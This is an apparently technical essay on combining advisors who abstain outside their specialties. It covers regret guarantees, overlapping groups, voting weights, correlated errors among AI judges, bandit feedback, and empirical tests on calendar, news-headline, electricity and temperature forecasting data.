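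Two situations satisfy the condition. In the first, a single advisor gives the likelier answer to every yes-or-no question in the context, and that answer always has a probability of at least ½ + β. Then γ is 1/(2β), or 5 if the likelier answer is always at least 60% likely. In the second, the context's best advisor leads every advisor who ever differs from it there by at least δ in every cell, and γ is 1/δ. If γ is 5 and we ignore constants, the fast rate is better than the ordinary rate only in contexts with more than about 155 questions.

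The lead has to hold in every cell because a lead in each context is not enough when contexts overlap. In Sun and colleagues' counterexample, a quarter of the questions always have the answer "no", a quarter always have the answer "yes", and the other half are almost coin tosses. One advisor always says "no" and the other always says "yes". The first context joins the "no" questions with the coin tosses, and the second joins the "yes" questions with the same coin tosses. Each context has a clear best advisor, with a lead of at least 1/6, but these two advisors disagree about the coin tosses. If the coin is biased by an amount of order 1/√n, a learner cannot reliably tell the direction of the bias from n questions. For any learner, there is a bias for which, with a probability of at least 28%, the learner's excess error on one of the contexts is at least 1/(14√(nP(g))).

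Infinite families of contexts bring further difficulties. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, show that fewer examples suffice when every context has a perfect predictor, but that the direct way to exploit this is computationally intractable. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) gives a method for that setting whose error is of order (log n)/n with n examples, and proves that no method can do better in general.

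### What overlapping groups can ask for

All these guarantees count a mistake equally in every context that contains the question. Blum and Lykouris show that problems arise when a mistake counts more in one context than in another. Many fairness measures use the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that a rule marks as positive) and the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that it marks as negative). Suppose each group wants the average of its two rates to be as low as possible.

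In their example, groups A and B are equally large and share 20% of their members. A's other members are all positive, and B's are all negative. Half of the shared members are positive, and nothing predicts which. A's own rule marks the shared members as negative and the rest of A as positive. It has no false positives and misses one in nine of A's positives, so the average of its false positive and false negative rates is 1/18, or 5.6%. B's own rule marks the shared members as positive and the rest of B as negative, and has the same average on B.

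A single rule has to treat the shared members the same way for both groups. If it marks a fraction p of them as positive, A's false positive rate is p, because all of A's negatives are shared members, and B's false negative rate is 1 − p. The best compromise is p = ½, which gives each group an average error rate of about 28%, five times the rate under its own rule, and more data would not lower it.

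The conflict disappears with plain error rates, because any treatment errs on half of the shared members and so adds the same 10 percentage points to each group's error rate. Averaged rates create the conflict because a false positive counts nine times as much in A, where only 10% of members are negative, as in B, where 90% are.

Blum and Lykouris also ask whether groups would want to take part. Low regret on every group means that no group gains much by leaving and using its own predictors, at least once it has had enough cases for the learner to learn from. Economists call this individual rationality. But a group can gain by hiding a predictor. Suppose group B is the whole population and group S is half of it. There are three predictors:

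- A global rule loses 1 on every member of S and 0 on everyone else.
- B's own rule loses 0.2 on everyone.
- S's own rule loses 0.2 on members of S.

If B hides its rule, the learner soon uses S's rule on S and the global rule on everyone else, for an average loss of 0.1. If B shares its rule, the average loss rises to at least 0.15. The global rule's poor record on S lowers its single weight, so the learner often follows B's rule outside S, where the global rule is perfect. Blum and Lykouris prove this for AdaNormalHedge, a specialist algorithm by Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire, and argue that similar algorithms have the same problem. The guarantee still holds, since 0.15 is below the 0.2 average loss of B's own rule.

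As with medicine and law earlier, the problem is that one record averages over two domains. Adding "everyone outside S" as a context would solve it here, because the global rule would then have a separate, perfect record for those people. In general, Blum and Lykouris remove the incentive to hide predictors by running separate multiplicative weights in every cell. This brings back the heavy burden of using cells, and they left open whether an efficient method could also remove the incentive.

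They also consider decision makers who see only some outcomes, such as a lender who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A guarantee for every group is still possible if the learner occasionally gathers outcomes at random, but each of their three methods has a drawback. One method's regret bound grows exponentially with the number of groups. Another's depends on the size of the whole population, which makes it weak for small groups. The third avoids both problems, but its bound grows with the ¾ power of the group's size instead of the square root.

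### The best fixed ordering

In 2010, Robert Kleinberg, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Yogeshwer Sharma proposed a different standard that needs no contexts, described in *Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019). It ranks all the advisors once and, on each question, follows the highest-ranked advisor who is awake. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the ranking that would have done best in hindsight.

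The two standards can recommend different advisors. Suppose A and B answer everything, while C answers only questions about contract law.

| Advisor | Medical errors (of 100) | Contract-law errors (of 100) | Criminal-law errors (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| C | abstains | 10 | abstains |

The best ordering is C, then B, then A, which makes 45 errors and follows B on medical questions. If the three subjects are contexts, the learner should follow A on medicine, and the best advisors for each subject together make only 25 errors. The ordering does worse because it must rank A and B the same way in medicine and criminal law, and A's poor record in criminal law puts it below B in both.

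If A abstained on criminal law, the ordering C, A, B would also make just 25 errors. So a fixed ordering can do as well as choosing an advisor for each domain, when advisors abstain outside their own domains. With contexts, the learner learns which advisor to trust in each domain, so A doesn't need to recognize where it is unreliable.

In other cases the ordering is the stricter standard. Suppose A and B are awake on 100 questions, and A is always right and B always wrong. B and C are awake on another 100, where B is always right and C always wrong. The ordering A, B, C makes no errors. A learner who follows A on the first hundred and C on the second makes 100 errors, but it has no regret against any specialist, because it matches A and C whenever they are awake, and B also makes 100 errors over the whole 200. A learner judged only by its regret against single specialists therefore has no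 reason to prefer B to C. It would have a reason if the second hundred questions were a separate context, because B is always right there.

Shayestehmanesh and colleagues point out that the mixtures Freund and colleagues used as their standard include orderings. A mixture can represent an ordering by giving the first advisor almost all the weight, the second almost all of what remains, and so on. But each round counts in proportion to the total weight of the advisors who are awake, so the guarantee barely constrains performance in rounds when only low-ranked advisors are awake.

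Competing with the best ordering doesn't require much data. Kleinberg and his coauthors treated each ordering as an advisor and ran Hedge on all of them. K advisors have K! orderings, so the regret is of order √(T × K log K), which is the best possible. For 10 advisors, the logarithm of the number of orderings is about 15, compared with 6.2 for the 500 advisor-context pairs. The obstacle is the computation needed to run Hedge on every ordering, since 10 advisors have 3.6 million orderings and 20 have more than two quintillion.

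### Why the best ordering is hard to learn

Varun Kanade and Thomas Steinke showed in 2014 that there is probably no efficient method when an opponent chooses both the losses and which advisors are awake. A method is efficient here if its computing time per round and its regret both grow only polynomially with the number of advisors, and its regret per round becomes negligible. They proved that such a method would also solve a famous problem in learning theory, the PAC learning of DNF formulas.

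A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an "or" of "ands", called terms, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and not vaccinated)". In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner sees random examples with the right answers and must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right on new examples from the same source, whatever that source is. It must do this in polynomial time, but the rule may take any form, which researchers call improper learning. For formulas with a fixed number of terms, three or more, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that finding a rule of the same form is intractable under a standard assumption, while improper learning takes polynomial time. The open problem concerns formulas whose number of terms can grow.

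Turning an "or" into an ordering shows the link. Each condition has its own advisor, who is awake only when the condition holds and then says "yes". A default advisor is always awake and says "no". If "fever" and "rash" rank above the default and every other condition ranks below it, the ordering says "yes" exactly when the patient has a fever or a rash. A learner that competes with the best ordering can therefore find nearly the best "or", even when no "or" fits the data perfectly. Earlier work had shown that this ability would be enough to learn DNF formulas.

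The DNF problem was still open in November 2026. Recent progress relies on giving the learner more help than PAC learning allows. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) obtained partial results for arbitrary sources of examples, but their learner can also query the correct labels of examples it constructs. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs* (2025) also relies on queries. It reduces the running time's dependence on the number of terms, k, from about 2^k to about 2^√k, and describes learning in polynomial time for larger k as a well-known open problem.

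Most of the evidence suggests that no efficient method exists. According to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed that learning DNF formulas from random examples would give an efficient way to prove that random logic puzzles of a certain kind have no solution, which many researchers believe is hard. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) derives hardness from an assumption about simple pseudorandom generators. In November 2026, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* reached the same conclusion even for formulas with short terms, assuming that the learning with errors problem, which underlies much of modern cryptography, is sufficiently hard.

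Kanade and Steinke's result implies that any of these assumptions would also rule out an efficient method for the best ordering in the fully adversarial case. Proving this without assumptions would be much harder, since it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

The difficulty goes away if the opponent has less control over who is awake. *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (Neu and Valko, 2014) assumes that chance alone decides who is awake on each round. If the learner sees every advisor's loss, awake or asleep, the problem is no harder than the ordinary game. If it sees only the losses of awake advisors, it can substitute each sleeping advisor's last observed loss for the missing one. Regret still grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but it also grows roughly with the square root of the number of advisors, rather than only with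 the logarithm of that number.

Shayestehmanesh and colleagues study advisors who drop out and never return, such as a provider whose contract expires or a model that a court bans for discrimination. With K advisors, at most 2^(K−1) orderings then behave differently, which is 512 for 10 advisors. The paper's algorithm has a running time per round that grows only linearly with K.

Neither exception covers advisors who fall silent on some subjects and speak again on others. Advisor-context pairs handle this pattern efficiently if the list of contexts is short enough to write down, because the learner needs only one weight per pair.

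## When trust by domain spreads influence

Suppose the learner keeps separate weights for each subject as the same three advisors answer their 1,000 medical and 1,000 legal questions, still with η = 0.2. A makes 120 fewer errors than C on the medical questions and ends with nearly all the medical weight. B makes 70 fewer errors than C on the legal questions and ends with all but about a millionth of the legal weight. Following A on medicine and B on law produces 250 errors, compared with 440 for C, who led when the learner kept one record per advisor. The learner makes some further errors while it finds out whom to follow, but Freund and Schapire's bound limits its expected total to about 288.

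A and B now each decide half the questions, so the effective number of advisors rises from 1.27 to 2. On any one question it is still 1, because a single advisor decides all the questions in each domain.

Separate weights can even reduce the number of advisors who influence a given question. Suppose one advisor errs on 10% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones, the other has the reverse error rates, and each domain has 1,000 questions. With one weight each, the advisors tie at 400 errors and have equal influence on every question. With separate weights, each has all the influence in the domain where it errs less, and errors fall to 200. The effective number of advisors stays at 2 overall but drops from 2 to 1 on each question.

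### When one advisor leads everywhere

Suppose a fourth advisor, D, joins A, B and C and errs on only 5% of the questions in both subjects. D makes 50 fewer errors than A in medicine and 100 fewer than B in law, so it gets almost all the weight in both subjects, and the effective number returns to 1. Following D means 100 errors instead of 250, so this concentration is an improvement if accuracy is the only goal.

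D doesn't need to be this good to hold most of the weight in both domains. If it erred on 9.5% of medical and 14.5% of legal questions, half a percentage point better than the leader in each, it would hold about 73% of the weight in both after 2,000 questions. The effective number would then be about 1.75. After 20,000 questions with the same η, D would hold nearly all the weight.

Influence therefore spreads across domains only if different advisors lead in them. When each domain has one steady leader, the effective number approaches

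1 / Σ (share of all questions that fall in the domains an advisor leads)²

where the sum runs over the advisors. The result can't exceed the number of domains, and it may be much lower. If 90% of the questions were medical, A and B would give an effective number of only 1.22. With ten equal domains, one advisor leading in seven and three others leading in one each, it would be 1.9. Whether any AI system leads everywhere, as D does, is an empirical question.

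### Voting instead of following the leader

Multiplicative weights is designed to match the best single advisor, so it concentrates weight on the leader. A learner that combines the advisors' answers can sometimes do better than any of them, which changes who has influence.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the advisors err independently. A "yes" from an advisor who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the likelier answer is the one whose supporters have the greater total weight, with

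weight of an advisor = ln(p / (1 − p))

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that no other rule has a higher chance of being right. Their first example is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the same theorem and points out that an advisor's weight depends only on its own accuracy, while its power to affect the outcome also depends on everyone else's weight. In the paper's example of three people with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third should decide alone. If the first person improves to 65%, simple majority voting becomes the best rule.

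The same thing happens when the learner looks at the three original advisors by domain. These are their weights, with D's added for comparison:

| Advisor | Overall accuracy | Weight from overall accuracy | Weight in medicine | Weight in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| B | 77.5% | 1.24 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| C | 78% | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| D | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

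Without D, the weights from overall accuracy are so similar that any two advisors outvote the third, which makes the rule a simple majority. With weights from accuracy by domain, one advisor decides alone in each domain. In medicine, A's weight of 2.20 just exceeds the combined 2.11 of B and C. In law, B's 1.73 just exceeds the combined 1.67 of A and C. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) calls letting one advisor decide alone the "elitist expert rule".

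Following each domain's leader is only very slightly more accurate than taking a majority vote. A alone is right on 90% of medical questions, and a majority vote would be right on 89.5%. In law the figures are 85% and 84.5%. Over all 2,000 questions, the majority makes about 259 errors, nine more than the domain leaders.

The learner would also have trouble telling whether the expert rule is right. Given the accuracies of B and C, A should decide alone only if its accuracy in medicine is at least 89.2%. After 1,000 questions, the standard error of A's measured accuracy is about one percentage point, so the record can't reliably separate 90% from 89%. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) studies voting when accuracies must be estimated, and finds that no single voting rule is optimal without prior assumptions about them. Because the two rules differ so little in accuracy here, I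 expect most organizations would prefer the majority vote if the errors are independent.

### D joins the vote

The best rule in each domain is to follow D unless A, B and C all disagree with it. Their combined weight is 4.31 in medicine and 3.41 in law, both more than D's 2.94. This rule is right on 96.8% of medical questions and 95.7% of legal questions, and makes about 74 errors in total, compared with 100 for D alone. For following D alone to be the best rule, D would need an accuracy of 98.7% in medicine and 96.8% in law.

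Measuring influence by voting weights can mislead, because different weights can produce the same voting rule. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the strongest members alone, while the best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the best rule, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. Weights of 0.47 for each strong member and 0.02 for each of the others give this rule, and so do weights of 0.26 and 0.16. The effective number calculated from the weights is 2.3 for the first set and 4.7 for the second, although both sets give the same result in every vote.

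A better measure of influence is how often each advisor could change the result by switching its vote. With D in the group, the other three can vote in eight ways, and D can change the result in six of them. Each of the others can change it in two of the eight ways the remaining three can vote. D therefore has half the influence and each of the others has one sixth, which gives an effective number of 3, compared with 1 under multiplicative weights for the same four advisors.

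The expert rule becomes rarer still when questions have more than two answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive the best weights for combining AI models on questions with K options. A model with accuracy p gets weight ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). They assume that the models err independently, and they shuffle the options so that an erring model is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. They prove that the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than each model alone unless one model weighs at least as much as all the others together. With four options, A's weight in medicine would be 3.30, and B and C together would have 4.31. A would lose whenever B and C agreed on a different answer, and the vote would be right 93.5% of the time instead of A's 90%. Agreement between B and C is stronger evidence with four options because two advisors who are both wrong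 will often choose different wrong answers.

### When advisors share errors

These results depend heavily on the advisors' errors being independent. Suppose that in medicine their individual accuracies stay the same, but C errs on every question that A gets wrong, and B errs on every question that C gets wrong. Then A is right whenever C is right, and B is wrong whenever C is wrong, so the majority always gives C's answer and its accuracy drops from 89.5% to 78%. If the errors in law are nested in the same way, from B to C to A, the majority makes 440 errors in total, as many as C. If instead no two advisors erred on the same medical question, the majority would never be wrong in medicine.

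So when the weaker advisors err wherever the leader does, they add nothing, and the leader should decide alone. This would also apply to D, however small its lead. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that weighted majority voting can do worse than the best possible rule when AI judges' errors depend on shared hidden factors or when the judges tend strongly to agree.

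Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found this problem in practice. Nine AI models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. On one dataset, the best model was right 84.2% of the time, while the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, whether or not the votes were weighted by each model's accuracy. However, identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers.

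Dependence between errors doesn't always favor the leader. Shapley and Grofman imagine three people, one of whom is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. The other two are each right 90% of the time. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so the best rule is to follow the majority when the vote is split and reject a unanimous answer. For more ordinary cases, they suggest grouping people whose errors are related into blocs and finding the best rule within each bloc. Each bloc is then weighted as if it were one person, so nine similar models might have little more influence than one.

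### Seeing only the advice one followed

So far we have assumed that the learner sees how well every awake advisor did. In practice, it may see only the result of following one of them, just as a client who takes one lawyer's advice doesn't learn how another's would have worked out. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It can keep an early leader ahead because the learner may not find out that another advisor would have done better.

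A learner might try each of A, B and C once in medicine and then always follow the one with the highest success rate. If A fails its only trial and at least one of the others succeeds, A's success rate stays at zero while another advisor's stays above zero, so the learner never consults A again. This happens with probability 9.3% and causes at least 12 extra errors per hundred medical questions from then on. In law, B has a 13.7% chance of being excluded in the same way. With separate records, the chance that the learner permanently excludes the best advisor in at least one of the two domains is about 22%. Splitting records by domain creates more opportunities for such bad luck, and the resulting influence doesn't reflect competence.

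*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that learners who never explore can fail in this way. Many initial trials make the failure less likely but don't rule it out. It can also occur when users explore for their own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a stream of users who each make a few decisions and see the results of everyone before them. The model has two options and a small cost for each try. A user may try an unfamiliar option early on in order to choose better later. Yet for any fixed number of decisions per user, there is a positive probability that users as a group give up on the better option after a limited number of trials, so average regret grows in proportion to time. The paper concludes that someone outside the group has to arrange exploration.

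There are exceptions. The same paper cites work showing that a learner that never deliberately explores can do nearly as well as possible when the questions vary enough and success depends linearly on their features. The variety in the questions then leads the learner to try different options anyway.

The usual remedy is to follow a less favored advisor from time to time. If the learner sends 5% of its medical questions to B and C, split equally, it makes about eight more errors per thousand questions than if it always followed A. This hardly spreads influence, since the effective number of advisors in medicine is still only 1.1. But it lets an advisor who has improved, or who was unlucky at first, build a record.

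Many bandit algorithms explore by choosing advisors at random in proportion to their weights, and then correct for how rarely they follow some of them. If the learner follows an advisor with 10% probability, it multiplies any loss it sees from that advisor by ten. This makes its loss estimates right on average for every advisor, including those it rarely follows. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) extends this approach to advisors who are sometimes asleep. Each advisor's weight grows exponentially with the learner's estimated regret against it, counted only over the rounds when it was awake.

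With K advisors in total and at most M awake at once, their method has an expected regret of order √(T × M × ln K) against every advisor over its awake rounds. The best earlier bound was K times larger, and no method can guarantee less than order √(T × M). For the 1,000 medical questions with A, B and C, the explicit bound is 81 errors, compared with 47 when the learner sees every advisor's result. The method's settings depend on how many advisors will be awake, so the learner must know this in advance or use a more complicated procedure. Nguyen, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Data-dependent Bounds with T-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees*, obtain a bound of the same order without that knowledge or the more complicated procedure.

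Both bounds grow with the total number of rounds, T, so they guarantee little about an advisor who is rarely awake. Nguyen and Mehta prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose an incumbent is always awake and usually right, and a series of poor newcomers are each awake for one short period. A learner that tested every newcomer thoroughly would lose too much compared with the incumbent, so there must be some newcomer it will probably never try. If that newcomer were better than the incumbent, the learner would have no way to find out. Any learner with the best possible overall guarantee can therefore have regret against some newcomer that grows in proportion to the newcomer's time awake, even when that time is of order √T, or roughly a thousand rounds in a million. The proof requires the number of newcomers to grow like √T too. The problem disappears with full feedback, because the learner can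 judge newcomers without following them.

### Monopoly and dominance

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that societies should worry mainly about dominance, where having one good gives people command over other goods, as when money buys office or office secures better medical care. He is less worried about monopoly, where one person or group controls a good, such as political office or wealth, within its own sphere. If one citizen wins an office that another wanted, Walzer thinks the two remain equals in the important sense as long as the office brings no advantage in schooling, medicine or business. On this view, having one ruler in each domain is a lesser concern than a ruler in one domain gaining power in others.

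Separate weights for each domain fit this idea well. Advisor A has a monopoly in medicine, but its medical record earns it no influence in law. With one weight per advisor, success in medicine carries over, as when A's early medical record kept it in control of legal questions.

D is a harder case because it wins each domain on its record there. Walzer considers the possibility that the same people might succeed in every sphere without converting one good into another. He accepts that such a society would be unequal, but doubts that an egalitarian argument could survive such evidence. I think this is a reasonable view of what D deserves, but it is less reassuring about what D could do. If D fails or someone corrupts it, medicine and law suffer together, however D earned its position. Someone worried about those risks would want to limit D's total influence, even if that meant somewhat less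 accuracy.

Monopolies within a domain can also be dangerous, but breaking them up adds errors, and how many depends on the method. Suppose that, without D, the learner draws an advisor at random but caps each one at half the weight in any domain, so that C shares medicine with A and law with B. The effective number rises to 2.7, and expected errors rise from 250 to 345. A majority vote adds only nine errors if the advisors err independently, but 190 if their errors are nested as described above. Walzer himself objects to breaking up monopolies because it requires constant intervention by the state, which leads people to fight for control of the state's power.

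### Who draws the domains

A similar objection applies to trust by domain itself, because somebody has to decide what the domains are. Suppose someone moves half of the legal questions into the medical domain, on the grounds that they concern hospitals, and that the advisors' error rates on them are typical of law. A now makes the fewest errors in the enlarged domain, 300 against 330 for C and 375 for B, so it decides three quarters of all questions, including 500 legal ones on which it errs 40% of the time. Total errors rise from 250 to 375. If someone merges the two subjects completely, C decides every question. The advisors' answers are the same in every case, so whoever draws the boundaries has considerable control over which advisor decides.

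Overlapping contexts weaken this power. If the learner already uses the enlarged medical domain, a critic can propose "law" as an additional context, and the specialist guarantees will then cover legal questions too, though the learner will need slightly more data. This works only if critics are allowed to add contexts and see the records. Even then, whoever runs the weighting still decides what counts as an error, how serious each kind is, how fast trust shifts, and which advisors to admit.

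One response is to have several judges weight the experts. In the model of *Towards Group Learning* (2022), each judge scores the experts with the log-odds rule, using their own estimates of the experts' competence, so no single judge's opinion determines the weights. But judges can share mistakes just as advisors can, and someone still has to choose the judges.

Another response is to drop central weighting and let people choose whom to trust. In fluid democracy, each person either votes or passes the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. Earlier theoretical work found that this could concentrate votes so much that the group became less accurate than under direct voting, even if people delegated only to those more competent than themselves. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more favorable conclusion by assuming that people may delegate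 to anyone, not just to their contacts in a social network. In one of its models, less competent people are more likely to delegate, and they choose a delegate at random. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and the choice leans towards competent people. In both, with high probability, the most votes any one person collects grows only logarithmically with the number of voters.

This relies on people making varied choices. If they all consulted the same accurate ranking and delegated to its leader, the votes would concentrate as they do under multiplicative weights. A cap on delegations could prevent that, but Halpern and colleagues observe that it would need a central planner to monitor and control them. The original objection would then apply again.

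### The case for a single ranking

Given these difficulties, one might prefer to use a single ranking of advisors for every domain. A single ranking is easier to explain and audit, gives nobody the power to draw boundaries between domains, and draws on more data about each advisor.

Keeping one record per advisor saves the most data when one advisor is best in every domain. Suppose the learner trusts D only after D has made 25 fewer errors than its closest rival. With an equal mix of subjects and one record per advisor, D makes 17 fewer errors per hundred questions than C, its closest rival, and reaches the target after about 150 questions. With separate records for each subject, D's closest rival in medicine is A, and D makes only five fewer errors per hundred medical questions. Reaching the target then takes 500 medical questions, or 1,000 questions in total. The delay reduces accuracy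 only slightly, because A is nearly as good as D in medicine. A single ranking reduces accuracy much more when different advisors lead in different domains, and in the original example it led to 190 avoidable errors.

A single ranking depends on the mix of questions, so the person who decides which questions go into the record can still influence which advisor ranks first. That advisor then has the most influence on every subject. With a separate record for each domain, manipulating the medical questions would affect only medicine.

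## Tests on recorded forecasts and decisions

Separate records help only if real advisors are good at different things or at different times. Researchers can check this by feeding past forecasts and outcomes to a learning algorithm in their original order and counting the errors it would have made.

### Calendar rules and news headlines

The first tests on specialists date from the 1990s. The calendar program that Blum studied suggested a place, duration, start time and day for each new event. Blum replayed 1,685 events from two years of computer scientist Tom Mitchell's calendar and 554 from a second user's. Each specialist slept unless an event met its two conditions, in which case it predicted the most common outcome among the last five events that had met them. The table gives the average accuracy over the four prediction tasks.

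| Method | Mitchell | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own decision trees | 53% | 43% |
| Specialists with equal weights | 52% | 56% |
| Advisors who are always awake, learned weights | 57% | 58% |
| Specialists, learned weights | 63% | 62% |

Learning the weights added 11 percentage points for Mitchell and 6 for the second user. Letting advisors sleep added 6 and 4 points, or 2 and 5 when Blum gave both methods a longer list of features. The comparison with the decision trees is a little unfair because the original program learned only overnight. When the specialists also learned only overnight, they scored 59% and 56%.

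With the longer list, the learner had 59,731 specialists by the end of Mitchell's data, but only 561 were awake for the last event. One of the top-weighted specialists predicted that a meeting with a single person from the electrical and computer engineering department would last 30 minutes. A specialist gained weight only when it was right and the combined vote was wrong, so the weights did not simply measure accuracy. When Blum rewarded every correct prediction instead, performance dropped.

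*Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization* (Cohen and Singer, 1999) used phrases as specialists to sort news by topic. A phrase had up to four words, possibly with gaps, and was awake only when it appeared in the text. Each phrase had two advisors, one that always predicted the text belonged to the topic and one that always predicted it didn't. Freund and colleagues cited an early version of this work as evidence that their framework was useful in practice.

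After training on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, the specialists made an average of 80 errors per topic on 51,991 new ones. A rule-learning program called RIPPER made 85, and Rocchio's algorithm, an older method that scores single words, made 91. Specialists limited to single words made 92, so the improvement came from the longer phrases. On a second set of headlines, the specialists that used phrases again had the lowest average error, but they did slightly worse than Rocchio's algorithm on the 12 rarest of the 20 topics.

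The Ireland topic had 1.8 million phrases. "Belfast", which appeared in 39 training headlines, 31 of them about Ireland, had one of the largest weights. But "protestant extremists claim", which appeared in only two, outweighed "west belfast", which appeared in 19. The algorithm raises a correct phrase's weight more when few other relevant phrases are awake, so a rare phrase can gain a large weight from very little evidence. Cohen and Singer froze the weights before testing, so the usual regret guarantees did not apply to the test.

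### Electricity demand

In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012), Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues tested specialists on data from the French electricity company EDF, including a Slovak data set with forecasts from 35 advisors for the hour before noon on 1,095 days. The researchers did not know how these advisors worked or why they abstained.

The French data covered 15,360 half-hours on 320 days, with 24 advisors from three families of statistical models. Twelve slept through the summer because they differed from EDF's main model only in how they treated heating. Another eight slept when EDF's staff expected them to do badly, such as around public holidays. The learner set its weights at noon each day for the next 24 hours.

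The table shows root mean square errors, which penalize large misses heavily. Typical demand was about 700 megawatts in the Slovak data and 56 gigawatts in the French data. The first three rows are benchmarks, and the second and third require hindsight. In the other rows, the learner chose its own settings as it went.

| Method | Slovak error (MW) | French error (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of awake advisors | 31.1 | 0.724 |
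| Best single advisor | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Specialist weights from each advisor's own errors | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Specialist weights from each advisor's effect on the combined forecast | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed Share, own errors | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed Share, effect on the combined forecast | 28.5 | 0.623 |

The "best single advisor" is a misleading benchmark here because its error covers only the rounds when it was awake. In the Slovak data, some good advisors tended to abstain when all the others did badly. This selective abstention, which the specialist guarantees cannot prevent, makes the best advisor's error of 30.4 look better than it should. Even when chosen with hindsight, a sequence of advisors that had to forecast every day and could switch at most ten times had an error of at least 32.1. In the French data, the advisors were more active in difficult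 situations, so the bias went the other way.

Weighting French advisors by their own errors was no better than a plain average. With a much higher learning rate, which puts nearly all the weight on the advisor with the best record so far, the error rose to about 0.78, almost the same as the best single advisor's. The learner did much better when it weighted advisors by their effect on the combined forecast. If the combined forecast is too low, advisors with higher forecasts gain weight relative to those with lower ones. An advisor with a poor record can therefore gain weight if its errors offset those of the others.

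Fixed Share, the older method for tracking a changing best advisor, gave the lowest error in both countries. Devaine and colleagues also found that the combined forecasts had large errors less often than the best single advisor did.

On the Slovak data, two of the best-performing methods kept changing the advisors' weights throughout the three years and did not concentrate the weight on a few advisors. This depended on choosing the right learning rate. The rate that the theory recommends was thousands of times too low, and on the French data it would have produced little more than a plain average of the advisors' forecasts.

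Starting weights also mattered in France, where 15 of the 24 advisors were versions of one model. Giving each of the three families of advisors a third of the initial weight cut the error from 0.724 to 0.696 when the learner judged advisors by their own errors. It made almost no difference when the learner judged them by their effect on the combined forecast. Splitting the weight by family resembles Shapley and Grofman's suggestion of treating related advisors as a bloc.

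These data don't include a direct test of sleeping, since the researchers could not compare the same advisors with and without it.

### Temperature forecasts in France

Two studies of French temperature forecasts make that comparison. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I* (2025) keeps all the advisors awake, while *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) lets some of them sleep. Both use 1,253 rounds of forecasts for 33 weather stations between March 2020 and September 2023, made 6 to 84 hours ahead. The learner keeps 594 sets of weights, one for each station at each of 18 forecast lengths.

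There are up to 11 advisors. Six are the raw and statistically corrected forecasts of three weather models. The other five are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the temperatures forecast by an ensemble, which is a group of model runs. The 10th and 30th percentiles are usually too cold and the 70th and 90th too warm, but they can be the best forecasts available when the weather is unusual.

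Deciding when to wake these four biased advisors is difficult because nobody knows beforehand when the other forecasts will be wrong. Pfitzner and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the error of the combined forecast without them. If the program predicts that this forecast will be at least 0.5°C too warm, it wakes the two cold advisors, and if at least 0.5°C too cold, it wakes the two warm ones. Otherwise all four sleep. They also sleep for the first 99 rounds, while the program gathers data. The other seven advisors are always awake.

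The learner is a second-order method called Bernstein Online Aggregation. The last column of the table gives the error size that only 5% of forecasts exceeded.

| Method | Root mean square error (°C) | Error exceeded 5% of the time (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.41 | 2.90 |
| Best single advisor for each station and forecast length | 1.37 | 2.80 |
| Ordinary aggregation, all awake | 1.24 | 2.53 |
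| Best fixed mixture for each station and forecast length | 1.23 | 2.50 |
| Aggregation with sleeping advisors | 1.21 | 2.46 |

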